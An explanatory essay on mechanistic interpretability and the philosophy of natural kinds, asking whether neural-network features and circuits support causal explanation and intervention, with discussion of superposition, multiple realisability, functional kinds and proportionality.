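# Whether the features and circuits found in neural networks are kinds that support causal explanation and intervention

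## Features, kinds and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the outputs of trained neural networks by studying the computations inside them. Some researchers sort a network's internal states by the properties that the states seem to represent ("features"), and others sort its parts by the jobs that the parts seem to do ("circuits", or types of "attention head"). Such a category is useful only if it holds up beyond the examples that suggested it. For example, a zoologist who learns that an unfamiliar animal is a mammal can predict a good deal about it. Philosophers call useful categories of this sort "kinds", and it is an open question whether the categories of interpretability are kinds.

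### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and then a stack of layers revises these vectors in turn. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For example, a head processing the word "it" may bring in information from an earlier noun. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero or something close to it. The vector that a layer computes for one position is called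 an activation. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors, and no engineer assigns a function to any neuron or head.

An activation of *m* numbers is a point in an *m*-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) calls activation space. If the numbers are the outputs of neurons, each neuron supplies one axis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how early work on image classifiers suggested that each axis might represent one property, with one neuron for red and another for vertical edges. In larger networks, however, many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a description based on a few examples of a neuron's activity misleads about the next example.

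The leading explanation combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a property as a direction in activation space, and the activation is a sum of such directions. In the notation of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), there are properties ρ₁ to ρ_d and directions w₁ to w_d such that

h(x) = ρ₁(x)·w₁ + … + ρ_d(x)·w_d

where h(x) is the activation on input x and ρ_j(x) is the degree to which x has property *j*. The superposition hypothesis adds that *d* can be larger than *m*: the network holds more features than its activations have dimensions.

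A space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and features that rarely occur together can share space with little interference. For example, two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). Each feature's read-out is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. If one feature alone is on, with strength 1, its read-out is 1 and the other two dot products are −½, which become zero, so there is no error. If two are on together, each reads ½ when it should read 1. If all three are on, the directions cancel and every read-out is zero. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, which means that few features are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study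 of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, connects the idea with compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from a small number of measurements.

The same example shows why individual neurons are hard to interpret. The first coordinate, which is one neuron's activation, changes whenever any of the three features appears, even though the features are unrelated and each has its own direction.

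It also depends on the cut-off, which is a non-linear step. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* therefore distinguishes linear superposition, where a linear decoder recovers nearly all of a feature's variation, from non-linear superposition, where only a non-linear decoder does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a related distinction between linear representation, which concerns how the activation is built up, and linear accessibility, which concerns whether a linear probe can read the feature. A network can represent a feature linearly without making it linearly accessible, so an analyst who searches with linear tools may miss features.

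Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks in which superposition clearly occurred. In networks trained on real images, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reported directions between the neuron axes that scored higher than the neurons on an automated index of interpretability. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it as one in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the formal definitions take the directions as given, whereas researchers studying a trained network have to propose which properties matter and then estimate a direction for each. A feature also need not be a single direction. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) treats the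 single direction as a special case of a scheme in which each concept occupies a subspace and has a shape within it. For instance, a loop would represent the hues of a colour wheel better than a line would.

### What "feature" means

Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions of "feature" and found difficulties with each. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", but they wanted to call it a mixture. If only properties that humans can interpret count, the definition excludes whatever humans do not yet understand. Their third definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, with curve detectors in vision models as the main example. This definition requires features to recur across networks, which is close to requiring them to be kinds, but it is awkward to apply because it refers to networks that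 may not exist. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead defined a feature as a unit that cannot be disentangled into simpler ones.

In practice the word covers four different objects, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list:

- a single neuron;
- a direction in activation space, along which the activation varies with some property of interest;
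- a latent, meaning one unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, few of them active at once;
- a node in a circuit, which is a set of connected components that, on the researchers' account, carries out one task.

A neuron is part of the network however researchers analyze it, whereas a latent exists only because someone trained an autoencoder with a dictionary size they chose. The latent may or may not match anything the network itself uses.

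Another ambiguity affects every item on the list. Williams points out in the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* that an influential early paper on circuits uses "feature" sometimes for things inside the network, connected by weights, and sometimes for things in the picture, such as a dog's head. Philosophers of mind call the internal item that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. An experimenter can establish exactly whether a vision model uses one neuron or a direction, which is a question about the vehicle, and still be wrong about whether the content is dogs or merely fluffy things. It helps to use separate words: "feature" for the property that researchers take a network to represent, usually identified with a direction; "latent" for the autoencoder's unit, whatever it turns out to correspond to; and "label" for the short description that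 an analyst attaches to a latent or a component.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) bases his account of when part of a model represents a concept on what concepts do for the people who have them. A child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never met, though perhaps only with positive numbers at first, since concepts come in degrees. He sets two conditions for a part to represent a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating it must eliminate or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. A part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at ordinary sums it could do before.

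Observation is enough to check a feature's activity, but checking its role requires an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to run as usual. Neural networks are unusually well suited to interventions because an experimenter can read and overwrite every number in them. Ablation removes a component or direction by setting it to zero or to an average value. Steering changes the output by adding a direction to the activations or holding their value along that direction fixed. An interchange intervention replaces part of an activation with the value it takes on another input.

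A part can easily meet the activity condition but fail the role condition. For example, a neuron might track question marks while no later part of the network uses it. Read literally, the two conditions together are still too permissive. A component that is active on every input, and on which all the model's abilities depend, would count as representing addition and everything else. An analyst has to add that the part is inactive where the concept is absent and that removing it does no harm there. Freiesleben's own verdict on single units was negative, because he found that they often coactivate only weakly with the concepts other researchers assigned to them and do not share those concepts' functional role.

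### Kinds and arbitrary groupings

Finding that a direction in one network meets both conditions on one set of prompts establishes a fact about that network only. Calling the category a kind means claiming that what is true of the members examined so far will also be true of others.

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, contrasts the terms "gene" and "fish fork". A definition of "gene" has to fit what biologists discover, whereas people can define "fish fork" by convention, more or less as they like. Boyd traces the reason this matters for induction back to John Locke. Suppose every sample of K so far has had some causal power because of its hidden structure. We can reasonably expect the next K to have that power only if we have reason to think it shares the structure, and an arbitrary definition of K gives us no such reason.

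Boyd holds that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Their members share a family of properties, though imperfectly, and causal mechanisms keep those properties together. His main example is biological species, in which interbreeding helps to keep anatomy, physiology and behaviour similar across members. No single property is necessary for membership. The account also allows borderline cases. New species arise through intermediate populations, so a definition that ruled out such cases would misdescribe evolution. For a type of attention head, a plausible counterpart to interbreeding would be a training pressure that produces the same cluster of properties in one model after another.

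Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, thinks this emphasis on mechanisms is misplaced. A homeostatic mechanism does not guarantee stability, since a thermostat on faulty wiring will not keep a room warm. Nor is a mechanism always necessary. Two fruit-fly species, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, are almost indistinguishable although they do not interbreed, and Slater attributes such likeness to common origins and the absence of anything to disturb it. He also raises a regress problem, which he takes from the philosopher Carl Craver. If things belong to one kind because one kind of mechanism sustains them, we still have to explain what makes two mechanisms the same kind.

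So Slater drops the mechanism and keeps the stability, which he compares to that of a clique of friends. Anyone who sees Peg, Quinn and Ralph at the mall can expect Sarah and Tim to be nearby. A cluster of properties is "cliquishly stable" when, for many of the smaller groups of properties within it, a thing that has the group probably has the whole cluster, and when these links would survive a range of changes in circumstances. Which changes they must survive depends on the inquiry. One of his examples is a generalisation from anthropology about the blood types of people of wholly Native American descent. An emergency doctor can rely on it because it would hold whatever the timing of a transfusion, even though a slightly warmer winter some twelve thousand years ago might have made it false.

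Khalidi, in *Cognitive Kinds*, also drops the requirement of a mechanism but keeps causation. He takes kinds to be nodes in causal networks, meaning properties or sets of properties that have systematic causal connections with others. Kinds exist in the world, and categories are the concepts people use to pick them out. Human interests determine which causal structures get attention, but they do not shape those structures unless people are themselves part of the causal process. Nobody can compare a category directly with the world, so the evidence for it has to come from how well it helps people generalise, explain and predict. Khalidi writes about the mind, where he expects the members of a kind to share a function but not necessarily a physical make-up, though how finely to divide such functional kinds is disputed. He counts artificially intelligent systems among the human creations that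 scientists can study as objectively as anything in nature, so the fact that engineers built a network is no objection to treating its features or circuits as kinds.

In *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon argue from taxonomic practice that most philosophers have demanded too much of natural kinds. Bacteriologists sort microbes by genetic markers, without claiming anything about causes, because the markers yield stable groups that other laboratories can identify again. Taxonomists who classify by descent separate a newly isolated population from its parent species while the two are still alike in nearly every trait, which serves induction poorly. Ereshefsky and Reydon therefore require only that a classification achieve the aim for which scientists devised it, and that its categories depend on some aspect of the world and not merely on what people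 think or decide.

Both conditions rule out some classifications. Phenetics, a school of taxonomy popular in the 1960s, tried to classify organisms by overall similarity, without theory. But organisms resemble one another in indefinitely many ways, and choosing which resemblances to count takes theory, so phenetics could not achieve its aim. Sorting activations by similarity alone faces the same difficulty. "Canadian permanent resident" fails for a different reason, which is that legislation determines who is one. Artefacts can meet the conditions, because people who have built a new device can still form hypotheses about its behaviour and turn out to be wrong.

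### Four tests

These philosophers' accounts yield four tests that an experimenter can apply to a feature, a circuit or a type of attention head, though the accounts were not written with sparse autoencoders in mind.

1. The category supports prediction about new cases. This is Boyd's demand, and Slater and Khalidi share it. A label that an analyst wrote after looking at fifty inputs should also pick out which unseen inputs will activate the component.
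2. Intervening on the category has a determinate effect. The source is Khalidi's view of kinds as nodes in a causal network, and Freiesleben's condition on functional role is the version for neural networks. Raising a latent with the label "coffee", say, should change the output in one definite way. If the result depends on which of several underlying states the experimenter happened to produce, the category has lumped together states that do different things.
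3. The effect is stable across contexts. Slater supplies this one, along with the proviso that the purpose of the inquiry decides which contexts count.
4. The category does not depend on one analyst's choices. It comes from the grounding condition of Ereshefsky and Reydon but is stricter, because they allow a kind to depend partly on people. A category that appears at one dictionary size and vanishes at another would fail it, even though the activations behind it are real enough.

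The accounts disagree about which of these tests a kind must pass. Boyd requires categories to fit the causal structure of the world, and he relies on mechanisms to provide the stability. Slater would accept stability without a causal explanation, so he requires prediction and stability but not a determinate effect of intervention. Khalidi requires causal connections but allows properties to cluster loosely. Ereshefsky and Reydon always require grounding, but for them prediction, intervention and stability matter only where the aim of the classification calls for them.

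Independence from the analyst also needs careful handling because two analysts with different aims may properly end up with different categories. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Life scientists study cells, organs and ecosystems without deciding which level is the real one, and similarly, one decomposition of a network might serve for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. But disagreement counts against a category when the analysts share an aim and differ only in settings that neither can justify.

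The aims of interpretability research also limit how much the permissive view can help it. An operator who wants a warning signal for harmful requests needs reliable predictions on the traffic the system receives, but does not need to intervene. Interpretability researchers usually claim more. Williams and colleagues characterise the field by its search for mechanisms, and they say a chief virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they show how one might change or control the thing explained. If that is the aim, features and circuits must pass the test of intervention even by Ereshefsky and Reydon's standard.

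## Whether functional kinds must be fine-grained to explain behaviour

Most categories in interpretability are functional kinds, since they group parts of a network by what the parts do, regardless of which weights do it. A functional description is finer-grained the more distinctions it makes. "Handles French" is a coarse description of a component, while "makes a feminine adjective more likely after a feminine French noun" is a finer one. A coarse category covers more cases but is more likely to group parts that respond differently to the same intervention. Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about how coarse a functional kind can be, mostly using brains as their example.

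### Multiple realisability

Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain could not be a type of brain state, because many differently built animals seem to feel it. If pain were a type of brain state, mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share some physical-chemical state that occurs exactly when they are in pain, and Putnam thought this almost certainly false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, functionalists instead identify pain by its causes, such as tissue damage, and its effects, such as a wish for relief and crying out. The physical states that play this causal role are pain's realisers, and a kind that can have several types of realiser is multiply realisable.

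Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as psychology and economics. Money can be gold, paper or shells, so a physicist restating an economic law about money would have to replace "money" with a long list of unrelated materials. Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would name a physical kind or appear in any physical law. If he was right, the regularity is visible only at the coarser level. In Zenon Pylyshyn's example, an American pedestrian sees a car crash, takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows about emergency numbers can predict the next key, but Pylyshyn held that someone who knew only the sequence of nerve firings and muscle contractions could not.

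Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that such kinds do not support induction, using jade as an example. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical structures. Suppose a geologist has confirmed "jade is green" on a thousand samples and then learns that every one of them was jadeite. The samples support a claim about jadeite, but they give no reason to expect nephrite to be green. Kim also argued, more generally, that instances of a mental kind with different realisers belong to different scientific kinds, because sciences individuate kinds by their causal powers and each instance has just the causal powers of its realiser. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, this implies that mental types either make no causal difference or are identical with physical types. Kim accepted kinds restricted to one type of structure, so "human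 pain" might be a kind even if "pain" is not.

Colin Klein made a similar point about brittleness in 2008. Materials scientists have learned a lot about brittle steel, but little of it holds for brittle glass.

Temperature is a harder case for Kim. In a gas it is the mean kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate in a lattice, it is a different quantity, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Yet two bodies at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they are made of, and an engineer who has checked this on metals can rely on it for gases. So a kind can support induction even when its realisers differ. Induction about jade's colour fails because nothing about being jade keeps the colour the same, whereas heat flow depends on temperature itself. Researchers have to check, for each functional kind and each generalisation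 about it, whether the kind is more like jade or more like temperature.

### Cao's argument for a fine grain

Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, accepts that mental states are functional states but doubts that they have many possible realisers. She starts from the functionalists' own definition, on which a component has a function because of the causal role it plays in the system's organisation. If a theorist could assign roles without regard to how the parts interact, the description would be trivial, since even a rock could then count as running any program.

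A single component of the brain often does several jobs at once, because evolution did not keep the brain's metabolism separate from its information processing. Cao cites some forty years of neuroscience against the familiar simplified picture in which neurons exchange all-or-nothing electrical pulses and everything else in the brain keeps them alive. Nitric oxide and other chemicals diffuse through tissue and affect cells beyond the synapse. Astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal cell (glia), help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses and movement towards chemicals. ATP supplies cells with energy and also acts as a signal between them. Dopamine has roles in reward, cognitive control and blood flow.

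Cao next argues that a function constrains what can realise it. Many things can do one simple job, such as catching a mouse, but fewer can do several jobs together. If one material in ten can meet each of three independent demands, only one in a thousand can meet all three. These numbers are invented, but they show why Cao thinks integrated functions can be realised in fewer ways than the functions of the single-purpose devices that philosophers like to cite. She adds that although the brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, probably no set of green-looking materials could do everything a brain does.

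On Cao's view, a functional description detailed enough to explain behaviour causally will fit few physical systems. Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's brain cells, one by one, with chips that keep each cell's input-output function, and thought the person would go on speaking as before. Cao argues that this function includes the changes a cell's responses make to its own state, because those changes affect its later responses. It also includes speed, because behaviour has to happen at the right time. A chip that passed on only electrical pulses would leave out much of what the cell does. An engineer couldn't simply simulate the missing chemistry, because simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes enormous computing power. A simulation that is computable in principle may still be impossible to build within the available time and space.

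The argument's starting definition is fairly safe, but its claim about the brain is more vulnerable. Showing that a chemical affects neurons does not show that a given behaviour depends on that effect, or that nothing else could produce the same effect. Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett have argued that a change in one part can compensate for a change in another, so that the overall function stays the same. Cao herself allows that one may perhaps ignore plasticity, the brain's capacity to change itself, over periods of a few hundred milliseconds. The amount of detail needed therefore depends on how much behaviour the description has to explain, and over how long.

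Cao's doubts concern the whole collection of functional states that make up an ordinary mental life. Her main concession is that she is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about "extremely specific capacities" shown under restricted conditions, because far fewer functional properties matter for these. She mentions artificial neural networks as relatively successful alternative realisations of narrow capacities, and cites work that compares them with the sensory cortex.

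The concession applies to a lot of interpretability research. A researcher who finds a circuit for completing one type of sentence and tests it on a single template is studying a narrow capacity under restricted conditions. A coarse label may work well there, but Cao's argument gives no reason to expect it to work when the same components take part in the model's other tasks.

She also warns against assuming that the same output means the same process. A chess program can announce its move by voice, show it on a screen or push a piece across a board, and people treat these as the same answer because they can translate between them. This shows that the answer can take many forms, but not that the process of choosing the move can.

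### Weiskopf, Buckner and fast enabling links

Fodor's defence of functional kinds relied on laws, and many philosophers now doubt that psychology or economics has any. Daniel Weiskopf therefore ties kinds to models instead of laws. He counts a functional property as a kind if it recurs in many successful cognitive models, even if no single part of the brain realises it. *New functionalism and the social and behavioral sciences* (Beck and Grayot 2021) lists the conditions he sets for these models. The evidence should confirm them, they should represent real parts of the system accurately, and we should be able to use them to work out what would have happened if things had been different. On each condition, he prefers models that do better than their rivals, other things being equal.

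Weiskopf describes three modelling practices that produce properties without a definite location. In fictionalisation, modellers knowingly add a component that does not exist, because the model will not work without it. In reification, they treat a process or a collection of processes as a stable object. He thinks this happens with mental representations, which many models treat as fixed items even though they depend on constantly changing neural activity. In abstraction, modellers divide the system by what its subsystems do and leave open which parts do it. The subsystems' capacities are real, but it may be difficult or impossible to assign each to a particular part.

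His example of a fiction is the "fast enabling link", from a model of object recognition that Hummel and Biederman published in 1992. The model identifies an object by finding simple solid parts in a line drawing and working out how they fit together. It has to track which properties belong to which part. If a drawing shows a cone on top of a brick, units for "cone", "brick", "above" and "below" all become active, but the same four would be active if the brick were on top. To separate the two cases, the units for "cone" and "above" fire together, and those for "brick" and "below" fire together at a different moment, so that later layers can group the properties correctly.

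This timing comes from fast enabling links, which connect units that detect edges likely to belong to the same solid part. When one of two active, linked units fires, the other fires at the same instant, and later layers keep the same timing. No physical connection could act without delay, and neuroscientists know of no brain mechanism that works this way. Weiskopf still counts the links as explanatory, because without them the model could not show how the visual system binds properties into objects.

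Buckner (2015), in *Functional kinds*, objects that such properties reduce a model's counterfactual power, meaning how well it can be used to answer "what if" questions correctly. The links do support some answers. For instance, if the edges of two different parts became synchronised by accident, the model would attach properties to the wrong part, and experimenters could look for that error in people. But the model also implies that moving the cells further apart would change nothing, whereas in real tissue the signal would take longer. The question of which drug would block the links has no answer, because there is nothing for the drug to act on.

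A defender could say that "fast enabling link" is a placeholder for whatever mechanism synchronises the cells. Buckner has no objection to such an abstraction, provided that researchers treat it as a sketch and go on to fill in the mechanism. He argues that functional kinds generally face a dilemma, since either the model makes some false predictions about interventions, or its functional terms stand for mechanisms whose parts a fuller model would describe. Neither option provides the mechanism-independent kinds that Weiskopf defends.

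Buckner tests for reifications with what Beck and Grayot call the "A without B" challenge. If a model contains two separate capacities, A and B, but the system cannot perform A without engaging the mechanism that performs B, then a model that treats them as two aspects of one capacity will predict better. For example, an analyst might label one direction in a network "sarcasm" and another "insult", but find that every ablation that removes either capacity removes both. An operator relying on those labels would wrongly expect to be able to suppress insults and leave sarcasm alone. The opposite error is to posit one component when several distinct parts jointly perform the function. Buckner thinks this also risks false answers, but where it does not, he would call it ordinary abstraction.

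Fictions are the weakest part of Weiskopf's account because they fit badly with his requirement that models represent real parts accurately. Abstractions are much more defensible because they imply nothing false about the system. The remaining dispute is whether adding detail about the mechanism always improves the explanation.

### Two defences of coarse kinds

*A Defence of Functional Kinds* answers Buckner by reintroducing multiple realisability. It argues that his comparison of functional with mechanistic models ignores the "what if" questions, taken from Lauren Ross's work, that only a multiply realised kind can answer.

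*Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* (Ross, 2020) replies to Elliott Sober, who used the example of smoking and lung cancer to argue that lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse. If cigarettes contain several carcinogens, the chemistry still explains why a smoker got cancer, even if the smoker does not want that much detail. At worst, Sober said, such an explanation "explains too much". Ross thinks he is right about a single case but misses the question Putnam and Fodor were asking, which was about a type of case. Describing the carcinogen in one smoker's cigarettes does not explain why smokers in general get cancer.

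Suppose that a third of smokers use cigarettes whose only carcinogen is A₁, a third use ones with only A₂ and a third use ones with only A₃, and that the three carcinogens are equally harmful. Removing A₁ from every cigarette would prevent a third of the cancers caused by smoking, while ending smoking would prevent them all. In Ross's terms, smoking has a wider scope of control over the effect, so it explains the general fact objectively better. She connects scope with proportionality, the requirement that a cause be described with exactly as much detail as its effect depends on. But she does not conclude that coarse explanations are always better. If every cigarette contained the same single carcinogen, removing it would prevent as many cancers as ending smoking, and the chemical explanation would be just as general.

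*A Defence of Functional Kinds* can use this reasoning wherever different mechanisms do perform the same function. If several kinds of brain synchronise their cells in different ways, a detailed model of one will not describe what happens in the others, but a functional model might. Not every philosopher would count such cases as multiple realisation. The defence also does not justify the impossible features of the fast enabling link, because a model that predicts no delay however far apart the cells are will be wrong about all of the brains.

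Beck and Grayot offer a different defence, that a model's purpose determines which lost answers matter. Their main example is preferences in economics. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as defecting while the other cooperates (payoff T), mutual cooperation (R), mutual defection (P), and cooperating while the other defects (S). Defecting yields T rather than R if the other cooperates, and P rather than S if the other defects, so each defects whatever they expect the other to do. This explanation applies equally to people and firms, because it doesn't depend on how they come to have their preferences. Adding neuroscience would not improve it and would make people and firms harder to compare.

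Beck and Grayot show that this works even when preferences are reifications. Someone might choose coffee over tea in the morning for the caffeine and in the afternoon for the taste. "Prefers coffee" then covers two mechanisms, but a café owner deciding how much coffee to order doesn't need to distinguish them. Beck and Grayot acknowledge that if beliefs and preferences share an underlying component, a model that keeps them separate will be wrong about what happens when someone changes a belief and tries to hold preferences constant. They reply that economic models are often not meant to predict the effects of such interventions.

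Buckner had anticipated this sort of reply and called it parochialism. If modellers can dismiss any false implication as outside their aims, they can no longer disagree about whether a functional kind is real. He asks functionalists to show how a kind could depend on more than one modeller's perspective.

The appeal to purpose, like Ereshefsky and Reydon's permissive view, does little to support coarse kinds where researchers want to intervene. Someone who labels a direction "refusal" and suppresses it to change a model's behaviour is asking the kind of question that reifications lead people to get wrong. Beck and Grayot themselves limit their case to the social and behavioural sciences, and say that extending it to cognitive science needs further work.

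### Matching the grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that much apparent multiple realisation comes from describing mental states and brains at different levels of detail. Philosophers describe mental states coarsely enough that a human and an octopus can both be in pain, but describe brains so finely that no two species match. If they described brains as coarsely as pain, human and octopus brains would have a good deal in common, and if they described pain as finely as brains, the two species' pain would differ too. As evidence, Bechtel and Mundale noted that neuroscientists study vision in macaques to learn about people, which they would have little reason to do if the mechanisms were unrelated.

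The warning about mismatched grain is sound, but it does not show that matching the grain will always remove the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. Aizawa argued that comparisons between species could succeed even if multiple realisation were true, so their success is not evidence against it. Carrie Figdor cited brain-imaging studies in which different areas were active in different people doing the same task, and sometimes in one person repeating it. Biologists use the term "degeneracy" for cases where structurally different elements can perform the same function.

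Lawrence Shapiro raised a related difficulty in 2000. If two realisers do not differ in the properties that matter to the function, as with an aluminium and a steel corkscrew, they are not really different realisers. If they do differ in those properties, he argued, few generalisations will be true of both except "numbingly dull" ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, answers with the real example of lateral inhibition, in which active cells dampen the response of their neighbours. It occurs in the eyes of both horseshoe crabs and mammals, and it sharpens contrast at edges. Suppose each unit's output is its own input minus one-fifth of the sum of its two neighbours' inputs. The output is 6 where every input is 10, and 12 where every input is 20. At the boundary between two such regions, the last dark unit and the first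 bright unit each have neighbours with inputs of 10 and 20, so their outputs are 4 and 14. The difference in output is therefore 10 at the edge, compared with 6 between units away from it.

The two kinds of eye achieve this with very different parts. The crab has a nearly random tangle of nerve fibres that uses histamine as its transmitter. Mammals have neatly layered retinas, with specialised cells that share electrical connections and use the transmitter GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that do it without transmitters. Interventions on the parts therefore have different effects, since a compound that blocks transmitter release will do nothing to a chip. But removing the inhibition itself, by setting the fraction in the example to zero, eliminates the extra contrast in all three. The coarse category therefore supports interventions on the inhibition, but not on the parts that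 produce it.

On the standard account, lateral inhibition also explains Mach bands, the light and dark stripes people see at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. If the inputs in the example rise from 10 to 20 in steps of 2, the output dips to 5.6 at the foot of the slope and peaks at 12.4 at the top, which matches the stripes. However, Weiskopf reports Luiz Pessoa's objection that people do not seem to see the bands at sharp boundaries, where this simple calculation predicts a much stronger effect. Weiskopf replies that lateral inhibition would still be a multiply realised function even if something else produced the bands. That is true, but the kind would then support fewer interesting generalisations, and researchers can be wrong about which behaviours a shared mechanism produces.

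Mazviita Chirimuuta would look for the explanation at a middle level. Living systems keep working while their parts change, so in her view the patterns that matter will not be obvious in single cells or even small circuits. She compares them to the spiral shape of a tornado, which lasts while the air moving through it changes. One test case in this debate is an experiment that redirected visual input in developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could still see, but less well than normal ones. Shapiro and Thomas Polger say that the function changed along with the tissue, so this is not multiple realisation. Chirimuuta objects that such strict criteria would exclude many cases in which organisms preserve a function despite a disturbance.

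Cao agrees that middle-level descriptions would be desirable but doubts that many multiply realisable ones exist. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* takes a position between hers and Putnam's. It counts neural plasticity and the differently built forebrains of birds and mammals as multiple realisation, but holds that evolutionary constraints keep the number of realisers fairly small.

### What the views imply for neural networks

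Physical realisation matters little for neural networks, because engineers can run the same trained model on different chips and get nearly the same outputs. It is still an open question whether networks with different weights, or different parts of one network, can carry out the same function by different computations. A network has no counterpart to nitric oxide leaking between cells, because one part can affect another only through operations that the code specifies. But its parts can serve several functions at once, as polysemantic neurons do, so the integration that Cao describes in brains could have a computational form.

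If Cao's argument carries over, coarse labels should do well in narrow tests but worse as the range of tasks grows. Two networks that give the same answers might reach them by different processes. But demanding tasks should limit the differences, and Cao remarks that the success of neural networks highlights how strongly a function constrains its implementation. She and Daniel Yamins have since developed the "contravariance principle", according to which harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends the idea, proposing in its subtitle "strong alignment for minimal solutions to hard tasks". So several networks that had mastered the same broad task might share a fine-grained kind.

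If Weiskopf is right, the same functional role should recur in networks whose parts differ, and it may be spread over many components. To support this, researchers would have to find the role in several networks and show that changing it has the same effect in each.

Buckner's dilemma implies that any useful label will either lead to a mechanism or go wrong under some intervention. Neuroscientists can rarely switch off one capacity cleanly to see whether another survives, but experimenters can run this test on a network thousands of times. A distributed role that predicted the result of every intervention, and that nobody could break down further, would count against Buckner. It would be hard to show that no breakdown exists when every weight is available, so the more practical test is whether knowing the mechanism improves the predictions.

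Chirimuuta's view suggests looking for patterns that survive damage. If researchers ablate one component and others take over its work, a description in terms of single components will wrongly predict that the behaviour stops, while a middle-level description might correctly predict that it continues. Bechtel and Mundale would want the researchers to check how finely they have described the function and the components before saying that the original and damaged networks realise the same function differently. If the damaged network makes different mistakes from the original, its function has changed too, as it did in the ferrets.

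Ross's account gives no general reason to prefer neurons, groups of components or whole behaviours. Suppose three separate mechanisms in a model each produce a third of its false statements. Ablating one would leave two-thirds of those statements, and a variable that controlled all three mechanisms would better explain why the model says false things. If a single direction caused all the false statements, the finer description would be just as general, and an engineer could also use it to decide what to change.

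## How to choose the grain of a causal variable

Ross argued for choosing "smoking" over a list of carcinogens as the causal variable, and she linked this argument to the requirement of proportionality. Philosophers have found it hard to state this requirement so that it picks out the descriptions scientists use. Most of their attempts start from interventionism, a theory of causal explanation that James Woodward set out in 2003.

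### Explanations as answers to "what if" questions

According to interventionism, a variable X causes a variable Y if some intervention on X would change Y in some circumstances. Tickling causes laughter in this sense, even though it would not make someone in a coma laugh. The intervention must affect Y only through X, so a doctor who gives patients a new drug and better nursing at the same time has not intervened on the drug alone. Anything that can take at least two values counts as a variable.

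We explain an event by stating the actual value of its cause and showing how the effect would have differed if someone had set the cause differently. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) gives the example of Andrew, who sneezes in direct sunlight. His sneeze is explained by the fact that he was in the sun and that moving him into the shade would have prevented it. Other things being equal, an explanation is better if it answers more of these "what if" questions. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) also adopts this standard, but acknowledges that explanations can be good in other ways.

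Because almost anything can be a variable, a single event has many explanations. Some name separate causes. A car may have crashed because the road was wet and also because the driver was angry, and either could have been true without the other. Others describe the same cause in different detail. The car may have crashed because it was going at 50 miles per hour rather than 20, or because it was going faster than 30 rather than slower. Proportionality is a rule for choosing between descriptions of the same cause. An interpretability researcher faces a similar choice when deciding whether to explain an output by one exact activation or by a range of activations.

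### Yablo's pigeon

The standard example comes from Stephen Yablo, who introduced proportionality in 1992. A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things of any shade, and at nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks at it. Did she peck because it was scarlet or because it was red?

Yablo answered that Sophie pecked because the target was red. Fang and Zhang, in *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, set out his reasoning in terms of "screening off". Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been red without being scarlet (crimson, for instance). A property is "enough for" an effect if it screens off all its more specific versions. The effect "requires" the property if no more general version screens it off. "Brightly coloured" does not screen off red, because Sophie would have ignored a bright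 green target. Red passes both tests, so it is proportional to the pecking.

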